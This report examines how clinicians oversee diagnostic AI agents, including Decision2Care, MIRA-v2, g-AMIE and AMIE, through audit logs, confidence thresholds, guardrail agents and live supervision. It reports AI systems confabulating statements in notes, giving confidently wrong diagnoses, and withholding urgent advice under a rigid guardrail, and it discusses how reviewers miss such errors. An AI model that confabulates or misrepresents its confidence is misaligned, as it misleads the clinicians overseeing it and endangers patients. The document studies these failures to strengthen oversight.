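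The two systems started with slightly different information. Decision2Care received the written history, which in 164 cases included some of what had happened in the emergency department. MIRA-v2 had to question a simulated patient instructed to limit what they revealed about those events. The difference may not have mattered much, since in a separate comparison with physicians on seven of the diseases, Decision2Care's weighted accuracy was 84.6% with or without the patients whose histories included emergency department events.

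The more important limitation for oversight is that Decision2Care doesn't interview anyone, so its log can't show a symptom that the person taking the history forgot to ask about.

Speed is useful mainly because it makes re-running a case practical. A reviewer repeating a case ten times, leaving out a different result each time, would wait about 22 seconds with Decision2Care and more than 15 minutes with MIRA-v2.

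### Taking a result out of the chart

Bao and colleagues took each patient's completed chart, removed one source of information and asked for the diagnosis again. Without CT reports, accuracy fell by 24 percentage points among the 303 patients who had them. Without ultrasound reports, it fell by 16 points among 146 patients. Removing the physical examination, the vital signs or the routine blood tests changed accuracy by 1.3 points or less.

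The clearest result was for pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas), which doctors diagnose partly from high blood levels of the enzymes lipase and amylase. When the researchers removed those two results from the 37 pancreatitis patients who had them, accuracy fell by 54 percentage points, or 20 patients. Removing any other source made no difference. This showed, without relying on the model's own explanation, that the diagnosis depended on the tests a specialist would expect. A hospital could use the same method to test whether a diagnosis depends on the triage note that reads "probable kidney stone".

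Removing results one at a time can miss evidence that overlaps, as in Afolabi and colleagues' test with blacked-out passages. This may partly explain the small effect of the physical examination, because a scan often confirms what a doctor has felt. Removing results in combination would address this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. At 2.2 seconds each, the 1,023 combinations of ten results would take under 40 minutes, while the more than one million combinations of twenty results would take almost four weeks.

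Some information is also hard to remove completely. If the written history mentions what a scan showed, deleting the radiologist's report leaves the finding in the chart.

The test shows only whether the final diagnosis depended on the lipase result, given everything else in the chart. If the lipase had never come back, the agent might have ordered a scan, so finding out what it would have done requires repeating the whole workup. Even then, the agent can only retrieve tests that the hospital performed. The records contained a report for 72% of the CT scans it requested, 63% of the ultrasounds and 15% of the MRI scans.

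A reviewer also has to allow for chance, because the decision model doesn't always return the same answer to the same request. Only 451 of the 546 patients got the same diagnosis in all five runs. If the diagnosis changes when a result is missing, the reviewer needs several runs with the result and several without it before attributing the change to the missing result. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) similarly argues that a single run of a clinical agent shows whether the agent was right but not whether it is consistent. Small fluctuations matter most near a threshold. When Bao and colleagues repeated their treatment questions on unchanged charts, the probabilities moved by only 0.012 on average, but 73 of 3,875 decisions to treat dropped below 0.5 and so would have been reversed.

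Re-running an old case also requires the old model, and Decision2Care mainly used Jev, a commercial decision model that the researchers accessed over the internet. Two alternatives that ran on a single local computer had similar overall accuracy, and a hospital could archive one of those. But it could not switch models between the original run and the re-run, because re-running a case on a different model mostly tests that model. For example, Jev was right in 82% of urinary tract infections, whereas one of the alternatives was right in 52%.

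### Which cases go to a doctor

A hospital that used such an agent would have to decide which diagnoses a doctor must check. MIRA-v2 works up the same patient five times, and software measures how close in meaning the five diagnoses are. If they differ too much, a doctor reviews the case. Otherwise the system keeps it without review, which crosses Liu and Liu's delegation boundary because nobody approves that particular diagnosis.

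Zhang and colleagues found that agreement separated right from wrong diagnoses better than the probabilities the model gave to its own words. When a simulated patient had no history to draw on and so made up symptoms, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Agreement also fell sharply, but the word probabilities hardly changed, and for pneumonia they rose.

At the chosen threshold, MIRA-v2 kept 272 of 551 cases and got 3 of them wrong. The other 279 cases, with 49 errors, went to a doctor. Some of the errors may be in the hospital's records. In one case, MIRA-v2 consistently diagnosed an inflamed fatty tag on the bowel, as the radiologist had, but the billing codes of the time had no entry for that condition and the hospital had recorded diverticulitis. The agent also made real errors, and in a separate set of published cases it repeatedly diagnosed bone marrow cancer in a patient whose high calcium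 came from an overactive parathyroid gland.

Decision2Care needs only one workup. At the end, the model answers one more yes/no question, whether this is the main diagnosis for this admission, and the system keeps the case if the probability of yes is at least 0.70. Bao and colleagues tested agreement among Decision2Care's own five runs as an alternative, but it was no better than chance at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones.

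The table applies each system's threshold to the same 546 patients.

| System | Kept without review | Errors among them | Sent to a doctor | Errors among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | 269 | 4 | 277 | 67 |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | 300 | 12 | 246 | 57 |
| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | 343 | 7 | 203 | 46 |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | 322 | 5 | 224 | 41 |

Decision2Care would defer 277 cases to doctors, who would find 67 errors, or about one in every four cases. Reviewing every patient would add 269 cases, nearly doubling their workload, but would find only 4 more errors. MIRA-v2 with Claude would defer 53 fewer cases and miss one more error, but it would need five workups per patient.

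These figures count the errors that reach a doctor, who may not catch them all. If reviewers overlooked a quarter of the 67, about 17 wrong diagnoses would get past them, four times as many as the threshold let through. Qazi and colleagues' trial, in which trained physicians accepted flawed advice from ChatGPT, suggests that this is realistic. Reviewers may also start to skim if they find three right diagnoses for every wrong one.

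Nearly half of the kept cases (130 of 269) were appendicitis, and Decision2Care diagnosed all of those correctly. It kept 139 of the remaining 398 cases, including all 4 that it got wrong. It kept only one of the 21 pneumonia patients and none of the 13 with heart failure. So a surgical unit that sees a lot of appendicitis would save far more work than a ward that mostly treats older patients with breathing problems.

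### Four confident mistakes

Decision2Care's four remaining errors show how well its record works in an audit. All four patients had a disease of the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas. Bao and colleagues asked the confidence question at every stage of each workup. In each case, confidence jumped at a single imaging report, from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85. When they removed that report and repeated the diagnosis, three of the four diagnoses were correct.

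In the remaining case, gallstones had caused pancreatitis. The ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the agent adopted that as its diagnosis without ordering lipase or amylase. The real doctors had ordered both, so the researchers could add the lipase result to the chart. The agent's diagnosis stayed wrong, but its confidence fell to 0.62, which would have sent the patient to a doctor.

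Lipase is another test that nobody ordered, and the log would hold no score for it. Decision2Care scores individual blood tests only after it has chosen laboratory tests as its next action. It never did so in this workup, so the log would only hold a score for laboratory tests as a whole. A reviewer could still query the model about lipase using the saved data, but would have to think of lipase without a low score as a prompt.

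One of the four may not be a mistake. The CT scan, taken the day after an operation to remove an inflamed gallbladder, showed bleeding in the abdomen. Decision2Care coded the bleeding, while the hospital's record listed the inflammation that had led to the operation.

The CT reports helped overall, since removing them for all patients made the system much less accurate. The researchers knew which diagnoses were wrong before they looked for a cause, but a doctor reviewing the pancreatitis case on the day would have seen a high-confidence diagnosis that matched the radiologist's report.

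Agents may generally rely too heavily on a radiologist's wording. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small model could identify the type of liver cancer from the records of 181 patients. In the half of the cases where the evidence looked most complete, the model was right 98.9% of the time with the full reports, 94.5% when the researchers deleted the radiologists' conclusions but left their descriptions of the images, and 84.6% without any imaging. Repeating the workup five times did not help, because the model kept making the same mistakes. With the full reports, a simple keyword search for cancer terms was as accurate overall as the model.

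### Why 0.70 may not work elsewhere

Bao and colleagues set the 0.70 threshold so that the system would keep about half of the cases. They used the confidence score only to rank patients from more to less certain, and they say a hospital would have to check the score's calibration and validate a threshold on its own patients.

In the study, the score was not well calibrated. Average confidence was 0.65, which was too low, since 86.5% of the diagnoses were correct. When the researchers replaced each patient's decisive results with normal ones, confidence was too high, averaging 0.38 while accuracy fell to 22%. The threshold still gave some protection, as the system kept only 4% of those cases. However, about one in six of the diagnoses it kept was wrong, compared with fewer than one in sixty with the real results.

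A different mix of patients can cause similar problems. Qiu and colleagues found that their model was right in 98.9% of the half of the MIRA-v2 cases it kept. On published cases from many specialties, it was right in only 55%. Larger models reached 81% and 86%, but no version was accurate enough to use without review.

They therefore propose that each hospital test its system on 120 to 300 of its own cases before it lets any diagnosis go unchecked. A cautious lower estimate of accuracy among the cases that the system keeps would have to reach 95%. If it didn't, the hospital could try five runs per patient if it had the computing power, and would otherwise send every case to a doctor. The rule is strict: if a hospital tests 300 cases and the system keeps 150, the rule allows three errors among those 150, or none if the target is 98%.

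### Only what is on the menu

Because Decision2Care picks from lists, it can't order a test that doesn't exist, as a model writing free text might. But it also can't order a real test that someone left off the list. For a patient with scurvy, the log might at least show a low score for a vitamin C test if that test is listed. Otherwise, the system can't find the deficiency by ordering the test, and the log will still look complete.

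Models can perform poorly when none of the listed answers is right. Stanford Medicine's *clinical ai has boomed* (2026) describes an experiment by Bedi and colleagues, who rewrote exam questions so that the correct answer became "none of the other answers". Accuracy dropped sharply, in some cases by more than a third, although the questions required the same medical reasoning.

Decision2Care's differential covers 12 diseases and "other". In a patient with a severe headache, "other" replaced bleeding around the brain as the most likely option after a normal head CT, before later tests pointed to meningitis. The final diagnosis comes from the much longer list of ICD-10-CM codes. But every patient in the study had one of the 12 diseases, so the results don't show how the system would handle someone with none of them.

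### Three clinicians read the log

The log is meant to help doctors catch mistakes, but the study provides only indirect evidence on whether it does. The study used old records, so no doctor acted on the system's output, and nobody reviewed its diagnoses with and without the log.

The closest thing to such a test was a review of Decision2Care's predictions of death, which it makes with the same kinds of question. Three intensive care clinicians each reviewed 72 cases without knowing what had happened to the patients. They first made their own predictions, then saw the agent's prediction and which records it had read, in what order and with what probabilities. A review took about 1.2 minutes. The clinicians found that the agent had left an essential record unread in 9% of reviews and had taken an unnecessary step in 56%.

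The clinicians rated the agent's prediction as at least defensible in 182 of 216 reviews. The researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that the agent got wrong, and its 90-day prediction was wrong in 33 of the 72 cases. Those 33 cases account for 99 reviews. The clinicians rejected the prediction in only 34 reviews, so they must have accepted a wrong prediction in at least 65 of the 99.

This is less damning than it sounds, because a reasonable prediction can still turn out wrong. Some patients die unexpectedly, and in 20 of the 33 cases at least two of the three clinicians had made the same mistake themselves. But these cases do show that a clear, complete record can make a wrong answer look reasonable to an experienced reader. The clinicians also differed in what they noticed, with one finding an essential record missing in 17% of cases and another in 4%.

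Bao and colleagues call for prospective studies of how clinicians use the record and whether it changes their decisions. In a first trial, which would need no new patients, researchers could give doctors the 277 cases that Decision2Care deferred, show the record to a random half of the doctors, and count how many of the 67 errors each group corrected.

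## Guardrailed AMIE: the AI interviews, a physician reviews afterwards

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that uses a language model to interview patients by text chat, work out what might be wrong and suggest what to do. It takes the patient's history itself, whereas Decision2Care starts from a history that somebody else has taken. Google trained the original version of AMIE partly through self-play, in which a model practises consultations by playing both doctor and patient.

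Many countries reserve diagnosis and treatment decisions for licensed professionals, so a hospital could not just let AMIE give patients its conclusions. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, therefore split the consultation in two. A modified system, guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), interviews the patient without giving advice and drafts a diagnosis and plan. A primary care physician later reviews and edits the draft and decides what to tell the patient. The physician remains accountable for the decision, much as when overseeing nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

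This is asynchronous oversight. On Liu and Liu's scale, g-AMIE's advice is at A2, but its interview is past the delegation boundary because nobody approves its questions.

### An interview without advice

The interview has three phases. g-AMIE begins with a general history, covering the main complaint, past illnesses, medicines, family and habits. Before each reply, it updates a summary of what it has learned and decides whether to keep asking. Once it has enough information for a first differential diagnosis, or reaches a limit on the number of turns, it moves to the second phase, where it revises its list of possible diagnoses at every turn and asks questions that should help distinguish between them. In the last phase, it gives the patient a summary, asks for corrections, invites questions and explains that a physician will review the conversation.

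The read-back can recover information that the interview missed. In one simulated case, an actor played Amy Zhang, a 47-year-old with burning stomach pain and vomiting. She didn't mention that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding in the stomach, until g-AMIE asked whether it had missed anything. She pointed out that it hadn't asked about this. A clinician who interviewed the same character asked directly about blood and learned that she had also passed black, tarry stools, another sign of bleeding.

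Patients want to know what is wrong, and a model trained to be helpful may tell them. A separate *guardrail agent* therefore checks each reply for individualised medical advice before the patient sees it. Vedadi and colleagues define this as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient, including tests, referrals and lifestyle changes. If the agent finds any, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts per turn to limit the patient's wait. When Amy asked whether she might have cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities and that a doctor would review her case.

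It isn't always clear whether a statement is information or advice. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations and agreed 80% of the time. The guardrail's underlying model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classified about 96% of turns correctly, but the researchers based the correct labels on the two students who agreed with each other most, so the model may do worse on more debatable turns.

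The restriction can also delay advice that a patient needs urgently. Telling Amy to go to hospital would count as advice under this definition, so g-AMIE told her to expect instructions by email, although she had just described a possible internal bleed. A real service would need an exception for emergencies, or an alert that brought in a physician at once.

### The note and the review screen

After the interview, another agent writes a *SOAP note*, a standard format for doctors' notes. The "subjective" section records what the patient reported, and the "objective" section records measurements and test results. The "assessment" gives the differential diagnosis with reasons, and the "plan" lists the next steps. The agent writes the first two sections from the transcript, then uses them and the transcript to write the assessment and plan. Finally, it drafts a message to the patient in plain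 language.

The physician reviews all this on a screen called the *clinician cockpit*. Vedadi and colleagues designed it with ten outpatient physicians, who all wanted a SOAP note and access to the full conversation. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, but not the transcript, and then either sends the message or requests a follow-up consultation.

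This arrangement can leave a good audit trail. The study kept the transcript, the original note, the edited note and the physician's decision, so a reviewer can usually tell whether an error began in the interview, the note or the editing. In one case, g-AMIE's note left out pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Comparing the note with the transcript would expose this kind of mistake.

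The audit trail is weaker on why g-AMIE asked the questions it did. The list of diagnoses that guides its questions changes during the interview, but the cockpit doesn't show the successive versions. The note-writing agent produces the reasons in the note from the finished transcript, so they don't record what guided the interview.

### Sixty simulated patients

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement with an *objective structured clinical examination*, which medical schools use to assess students on actors playing patients. Actors performed each of 60 scenarios three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The control groups contained 20 physicians, 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, these clinicians had to withhold advice, write a SOAP note and draft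 a message.

Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the cases in the cockpit. The researchers asked them to act as if they were responsible for the patient and did not tell them who had done the interview. The blinding was probably imperfect, since g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians'. Independent physicians rated the results.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
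|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that avoided advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Listed warning signs covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Recommended next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |
| Message sent, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Favourable rating for the reviewed case as a whole | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

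Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model behind g-AMIE, scored the diagnoses and next steps against an answer key. A model might overrate text in its own style, but the physicians who rated the cases also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses and plans. All three groups did worst on the plans. Raters often found missing tests or treatments, and each group sometimes failed to recommend more urgent care when the patient needed it.

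g-AMIE's lapses into advice were mostly minor. Raters found that it definitely gave advice in none of its interviews, compared with 15% for physicians and 5% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants. One of its borderline replies suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. By contrast, one physician told a pregnant patient with epilepsy to have a blood test because her dose needed adjusting. Only one rater judged each conversation, so small differences between the groups are weak evidence.

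These results are poor evidence that g-AMIE is better than clinicians. In *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Stutz and Harris (2025) warn that the workflow probably underestimates clinicians' abilities significantly. None of the clinicians had trained for it. Physicians in particular learn to link their questions to a diagnosis as they go and are used to telling patients what they think. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants also had more years of practice than the physicians, which may help explain why they did better.

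The study also had no group in which one physician handled the whole consultation normally, so it can't show whether patients would do better with g-AMIE and a reviewer than with an ordinary appointment. It gives better evidence about the review itself, because the raters saw each note before and after the physician edited it.

### What the physicians' edits did

The reviewing physicians edited a lot. They thought about 40% of sections across the three groups needed changing for a clinically important reason, and 50% of g-AMIE's plans did. They often added a missing test or a recommendation for more urgent care. They also spent time shortening g-AMIE's notes, for example by deleting the reasons for its diagnoses.

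Independent raters judged that the reviewing physician's edits made the diagnosis better in 4 of g-AMIE's 60 cases, worse in 13 and no better or worse in 43. Edits improved the diagnosis more often in the control groups, in 12 of the physicians' cases and 10 of those from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Edits to g-AMIE's plans tended to make the choice of tests worse and the follow-up arrangements better. The raters also judged that the reviewing physician had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 26 of g-AMIE's cases.

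One reason may be that g-AMIE's diagnoses started out better, so edits were less likely to improve them and more likely to make them worse. The physicians and raters may also have had different purposes. Some physicians said they were editing for several readers, including the patient, other clinicians and the billing department, whereas the raters compared the diagnoses with an answer key. A physician who cut a reasonable but unlikely diagnosis to shorten the note could score lower without endangering anyone.

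Still, a hospital can't assume that a diagnosis is better because a physician has reviewed it. The strongest reason to keep the review is that it might catch a rare, dangerous error, but this study was too small to test that. If g-AMIE made such an error in one case in 200, there would be a 74% chance of seeing none in 60 cases. The researchers also didn't plant errors in the notes, as Qazi and colleagues did in their trial of automation bias, so we don't know how many serious errors these physicians would have caught.

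Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a full consultation by text in an earlier AMIE study. Physicians asked for a follow-up in 4 of the 60 cases, and if each follow-up takes as long as a full consultation, the overall saving falls to about a third. The consultations in the earlier study were also typed, and spoken ones may be faster.

Physicians using g-AMIE save time by skipping the interview, since checking a draft is slow even when the draft is good. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work and changed only about 8% of the content, but saved no time because they still had to verify everything. The g-AMIE reviewers also found editing mentally demanding, and they took slightly longer to review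 g-AMIE's long notes than the clinicians' notes.

### Judging a case from the system's own summary

The main attraction of asynchronous oversight is that the physician doesn't have to be available when the patient is. With g-AMIE, a patient could describe their symptoms at midnight and a physician could review the case at nine the next morning. Some other systems need a clinician to respond quickly. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), which tested AMIE on real patients under live supervision, gives the example of Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan. A physician has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes.

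In exchange, the physician has to judge a patient they haven't met and can't question during the review. They rely on a history shaped by g-AMIE's questions and on a summary it also wrote. As with a workup by MIRA, the diagnosis will usually be consistent with the information in the file.

The transcript is the main protection against a misleading summary, because anyone who checks the note against it can see statements the conversation didn't support. Vedadi and colleagues estimated that such confabulations occurred at a rate of 12.5% in g-AMIE's notes. Similar errors of memory occurred at rates of 21% for the physicians and 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Reviewing physicians in the study consistently corrected g-AMIE's confabulations, which is encouraging.

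A missing fact is easier to overlook. Amy Zhang told g-AMIE that she took ibuprofen for headaches. Ibuprofen can cause stomach ulcers and make them bleed, and an ulcer was her most likely diagnosis. The physician approved a message telling her to avoid spicy food, large meals and alcohol, but it didn't mention ibuprofen. The physician had edited the draft to add a useful warning to go to hospital if the vomiting returned. Her ibuprofen use was in the transcript on the same screen, but nothing in the draft prompted them to look for it.

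If g-AMIE never asked a question, the physician won't find the answer in the transcript. Getting it requires a follow-up consultation, even if a single question would be enough. In interviews after the study, physicians asked for more choices, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or sending an ambulance. They also said they would always want to verify certain warning signs themselves. Physicians may therefore have approved so many of g-AMIE's messages partly because they had no option between sending the message and requesting another consultation. g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was wrong in about 11 of the 60 cases, yet physicians requested only 4 follow-ups. Some of the decisions not to request one may have been sensible, because a patient can be sent for the right test even when the message lists the wrong disease first.

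The physician could answer first, as in Everett and colleagues' trial, by diagnosing from the transcript before opening the note, though that would use up some of the time saved. A short exchange with the patient would let the physician ask questions the AI missed, but the physician would then have to wait for the patient to reply.

Even this form of review may be hard to sustain for very large numbers of patients. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) argues that having clinicians review every AI output fails at scale and may even reduce safety, because people can't stay vigilant. The paper draws on more than 350,000 conversations with a coaching tool that patients use between therapy sessions. It proposes instead a combination of preventive design, real-time monitoring and regular evaluation by clinicians. This approach is harder to apply to g-AMIE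 because its messages contain diagnoses and treatment plans. If physicians reviewed only a sample, the other patients would receive medical decisions that no licensed professional had authorised.

All of this evidence comes from text chats with actors playing prepared scenarios. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the company's later work on removing the restriction to text. A recording would let the reviewing physician see and hear the patient, though watching it could take as long as doing the interview.

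### Plans that cite guidelines

Another version of AMIE gives a reviewer more material to check. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) extends the system from diagnosis to care over several visits. One agent talks to the patient while a slower one works on the treatment plan. The slower agent cross-references hundreds of pages of clinical guidance (Schaekermann, 2026, *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health*). The plan includes a case analysis, treatment goals, and recommended tests and treatments with citations.

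A physician can look up a cited guideline and judge whether it applies to the patient, which is quicker than working out a plan from scratch. In a simulation with 100 multi-visit scenarios, specialists rated AMIE's management reasoning as comparable to that of 21 primary care physicians. AMIE's plans were more precise and followed guidelines more closely.

Critics question how much the guideline result means. In the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions, Julie Jacko points out that the researchers built AMIE to retrieve guidelines and organise its plans around them, whereas doctors don't have to follow guidelines in the same way. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre adds that adhering to guidelines this closely may not help patients who need adapted, flexible care. For example, an elderly patient with five diseases might end up with a dozen medicines if a doctor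 followed a separate guideline for each disease, and the combination could be harmful even if every citation were correct.

One of the journal's referees also noted that the guidelines appeared to be entirely British, while the physicians in the comparison worked in India and Canada. Some physicians may have lost marks for following good local practice.

Another referee objected to errors in AMIE's intermediate reasoning. In a case of depression, AMIE had considered teaching the patient the emergency signs of heart attack and stroke, which were irrelevant. The mistake didn't reach the final plan, but the referee argued that such errors would sometimes lead to a wrong answer. A physician who checked only the finished plan and its citations couldn't tell how often AMIE had come close to a wrong answer. The researchers agreed to release all 120 scenarios used for development and testing, which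 will let outsiders look for such errors in other systems. They have not released AMIE's model weights, so a hospital can't run the same tests on AMIE.

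## AMIE in a Boston clinic: a physician watches every conversation

Google first tried AMIE on real patients at Healthcare Associates, a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. From April to November 2025, 100 adults completed a text interview with it up to five days before an urgent care visit. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* reported the results in March 2026. In October, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication in *The Lancet*.

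g-AMIE had kept its diagnoses for the reviewing physician, but the Boston version told patients what might be wrong. After a similar interview, it listed possible diagnoses for them to discuss with a doctor. If the patient asked, it also suggested next steps to raise at the visit. Nobody approved these messages before the patient read them. Instead, a physician watched each conversation as it happened.

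### Who could take part

The clinic's triage staff had decided that these patients didn't need emergency care, so someone like the woman with suspected appendicitis could not have taken part. Participants had to be existing patients with a single complaint, speak English as their primary language, and have a laptop or desktop computer. The researchers excluded anyone known to be pregnant and anyone seeking help with their mental health.

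These exclusions relied on the complaint in the patient's chart, which wasn't always what the patient wanted to talk about. During the interview, one patient turned out to have a concern related to pregnancy and another a concern related to mental health, so neither could continue in the study. A clinic that wanted to exclude such patients from using AMIE would need a way to identify them during the interview.

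Of the 114 people who started, another 12 dropped out because of technical problems or departures from the protocol. Two of the 100 who finished never had their scheduled visit, which left 98 for the analysis. About half of the 98 were under 50, whereas more than half of the practice's urgent care visits during the study were by people over 60.

### What the supervisor did

Seven board-certified internists shared the supervision, with one assigned to each conversation. The patient joined a video call and shared their screen, and the supervisor followed the chat with their own camera and microphone off. The supervisors had trained to interrupt if they saw any of the following:

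1. an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
2. significant emotional distress related to the conversation with the AI
3. anything in the conversation that the supervisor judged could cause clinical harm
4. a request from the patient to end the session

Right after the chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same call to answer concerns, clarify information and correct any errors or invented statements. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment while hospital staff checked the transcripts and other data to see whether the supervision was working, and this review led to no changes.

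A supervisor saw each message when the patient did, so they could correct a bad message but not stop the patient from reading it. While the patient was still there, they could also ask a question AMIE had missed. The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's interviews had to request another consultation to do that.

The clinician who later saw the patient was never the supervisor. This clinician received the transcript and an automatic summary with the possible diagnoses. The researchers withheld AMIE's management plan, which they kept for a later comparison, and its reasoning traces, which were too long to read before a visit. When a resident saw the patient, only the resident received the documents, although an attending physician oversaw the final plan.

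### No stops, but some corrections

The supervisors never had to stop a conversation under the four criteria, but they made remarks to three patients. In one case, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, and the patient turned out not to have one. In another, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still in the future.

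Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which appeared days after Google announced the *Lancet* publication, gives a higher count. It reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. Either count shows how much the supervisors contributed better than the number of conversations they stopped, because they could fix a small problem without ending the conversation.

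The supervisors' corrections may not have reached everyone who needed them. Supervisors gave them to the patient aloud, while the treating clinician got the chat transcript and summary. The published protocol doesn't describe adding the corrections to those documents. If they weren't added, anyone reviewing the file later would also see AMIE's mistakes without the corrections.

### What zero in 100 can establish

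A study can find no stops because they are very rare or because it was too small to encounter one. If a fraction *p* of conversations would lead to a stop, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing none in 100 is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

With *p* at 3%, this is about 5%. So even if 3 in every 100 conversations warranted a stop, about one in twenty studies of this size would include none. The *rule of three* is a shortcut for this calculation. If an event doesn't occur in *n* trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*, which here is 3/100, or 3%.

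The practice had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. If AMIE had interviewed all those patients, a 3% rate would have meant about 44 stops. The true rate could be far lower, but 100 conversations are too few to show that. Bringing the upper limit down to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations with no stops, or about 4,700 with one.

The study's results do make it unlikely that problems are very frequent. If one conversation in ten had warranted a stop, the chance of seeing none would have been about 1 in 38,000.

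The 3% limit also applies only if all 100 patients used the same system, but the researchers changed AMIE's underlying model after 50 conversations. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because AMIE had become slow, and they expected little loss of performance. If the two models differ in safety, however, each was tested in only about 50 conversations, and the upper limit for each is about 6%.

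Supervisors may also have missed some conversations that warranted a stop. If they noticed only half of them, the upper limit on the share of such conversations would again be about 6%. The researchers could have measured how often supervisors miss problems by showing them simulated chats with planted errors, much as Qazi and colleagues did with written advice.

The limit also doesn't apply to the patients the study left out. None of the participants needed emergency care, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE would recognise a real patient who did. Participants also knew that a physician was watching, which the researchers suggest may have discouraged them from challenging AMIE with material they had found online. Such challenges can make a model's answers less safe.

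### Diagnoses and treatment plans

Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who hadn't seen AMIE's output reviewed the patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list for 88 of the 98 patients (90%), in the top three for 73 (about 75%), and first for 55 (56%).

These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 52 patients, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, and that clinician may have read AMIE's list before the visit. If the list swayed the clinician, AMIE would get credit for a diagnosis it had suggested. This problem is less likely to affect the 46 diagnoses confirmed by a test. AMIE's accuracy was still high for those patients, though somewhat lower than for the others.

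Eight physicians also rated the diagnoses and plans of AMIE and the treating clinicians without being told which were which. Three of them rated each case, and the table shows how many cases had a median rating in the top category.

| Measure | AMIE, of 98 | Treating clinicians, of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 59 | 66 |
| Appropriateness of the plan | 64 | 74 |
| Safety of the plan | 86 | 87 |
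| Practicality of the plan | 73 | 91 |
| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | 66 | 86 |

Only the differences in practicality and cost-effectiveness were statistically significant. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, by Google researchers Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), calls these gaps expected, because AMIE couldn't examine the patient or read the health record. The clinicians could do both and also knew the clinic. Many had also read AMIE's interview, so the ratings don't show how well they would have done without it.

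The raters could partly tell the sources apart. They guessed in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct. To hide the source, the researchers had also cut each pair of diagnosis lists to the same length. AMIE's list was usually longer, so the raters often didn't see all of it.

Two of AMIE's plans scored 2 out of 5 for safety, on a scale where 1 meant likely to cause avoidable harm. None of the clinicians' plans scored below 3. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, but it shows a limit of the finding that supervisors stopped no conversations. The supervisors were judging the conversations, and AMIE's full plans never reached a patient.

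### AMIE's confidence was no guide to its errors

The system logged AMIE's working differential during the conversation, with a probability for each diagnosis. The log contained more than g-AMIE's reviewers could see on their screen, and it let the researchers follow how the differential changed. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the probabilities and score the diagnoses at each turn.

AMIE's stated confidence rose during the conversation whether or not its leading diagnosis was right. In the successful conversations, its differential was already more accurate after the first turn than in the unsuccessful ones, and it improved with further questions. In the unsuccessful conversations, it ended about as accurate as it started. A hospital therefore couldn't safely use this confidence to decide which interviews a physician should check, the way Decision2Care's designers used its confidence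 score.

The researchers conclude that giving physicians the reasoning traces would probably not improve their diagnoses. That is plausible if the physicians would take AMIE's confidence at face value. But a trace might still help a reviewer find where AMIE settled on a wrong idea, and the study didn't test either use.

### Whether the clinicians read the interview

The treating clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. They had read the transcript or summary for 44 of these (73%) and said they hadn't had a chance to for the other 16. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's health record, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it. It is not known how often clinicians read the material for the 38 visits without a survey.

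The clinicians found the material helpful in 33 of the 44 visits and somewhat unhelpful in 4. They thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25 visits (57%) and definitely or probably hadn't in 8. They rated it somewhat harmful in one visit.

In interviews, clinicians said they spent less of the visit gathering information and more verifying what AMIE had gathered. This could leave more time for the patient's concerns, but it also gives AMIE's questions more influence over the visit. Some supervisors warned that clinicians might rely on AMIE too much or anchor on its diagnoses.

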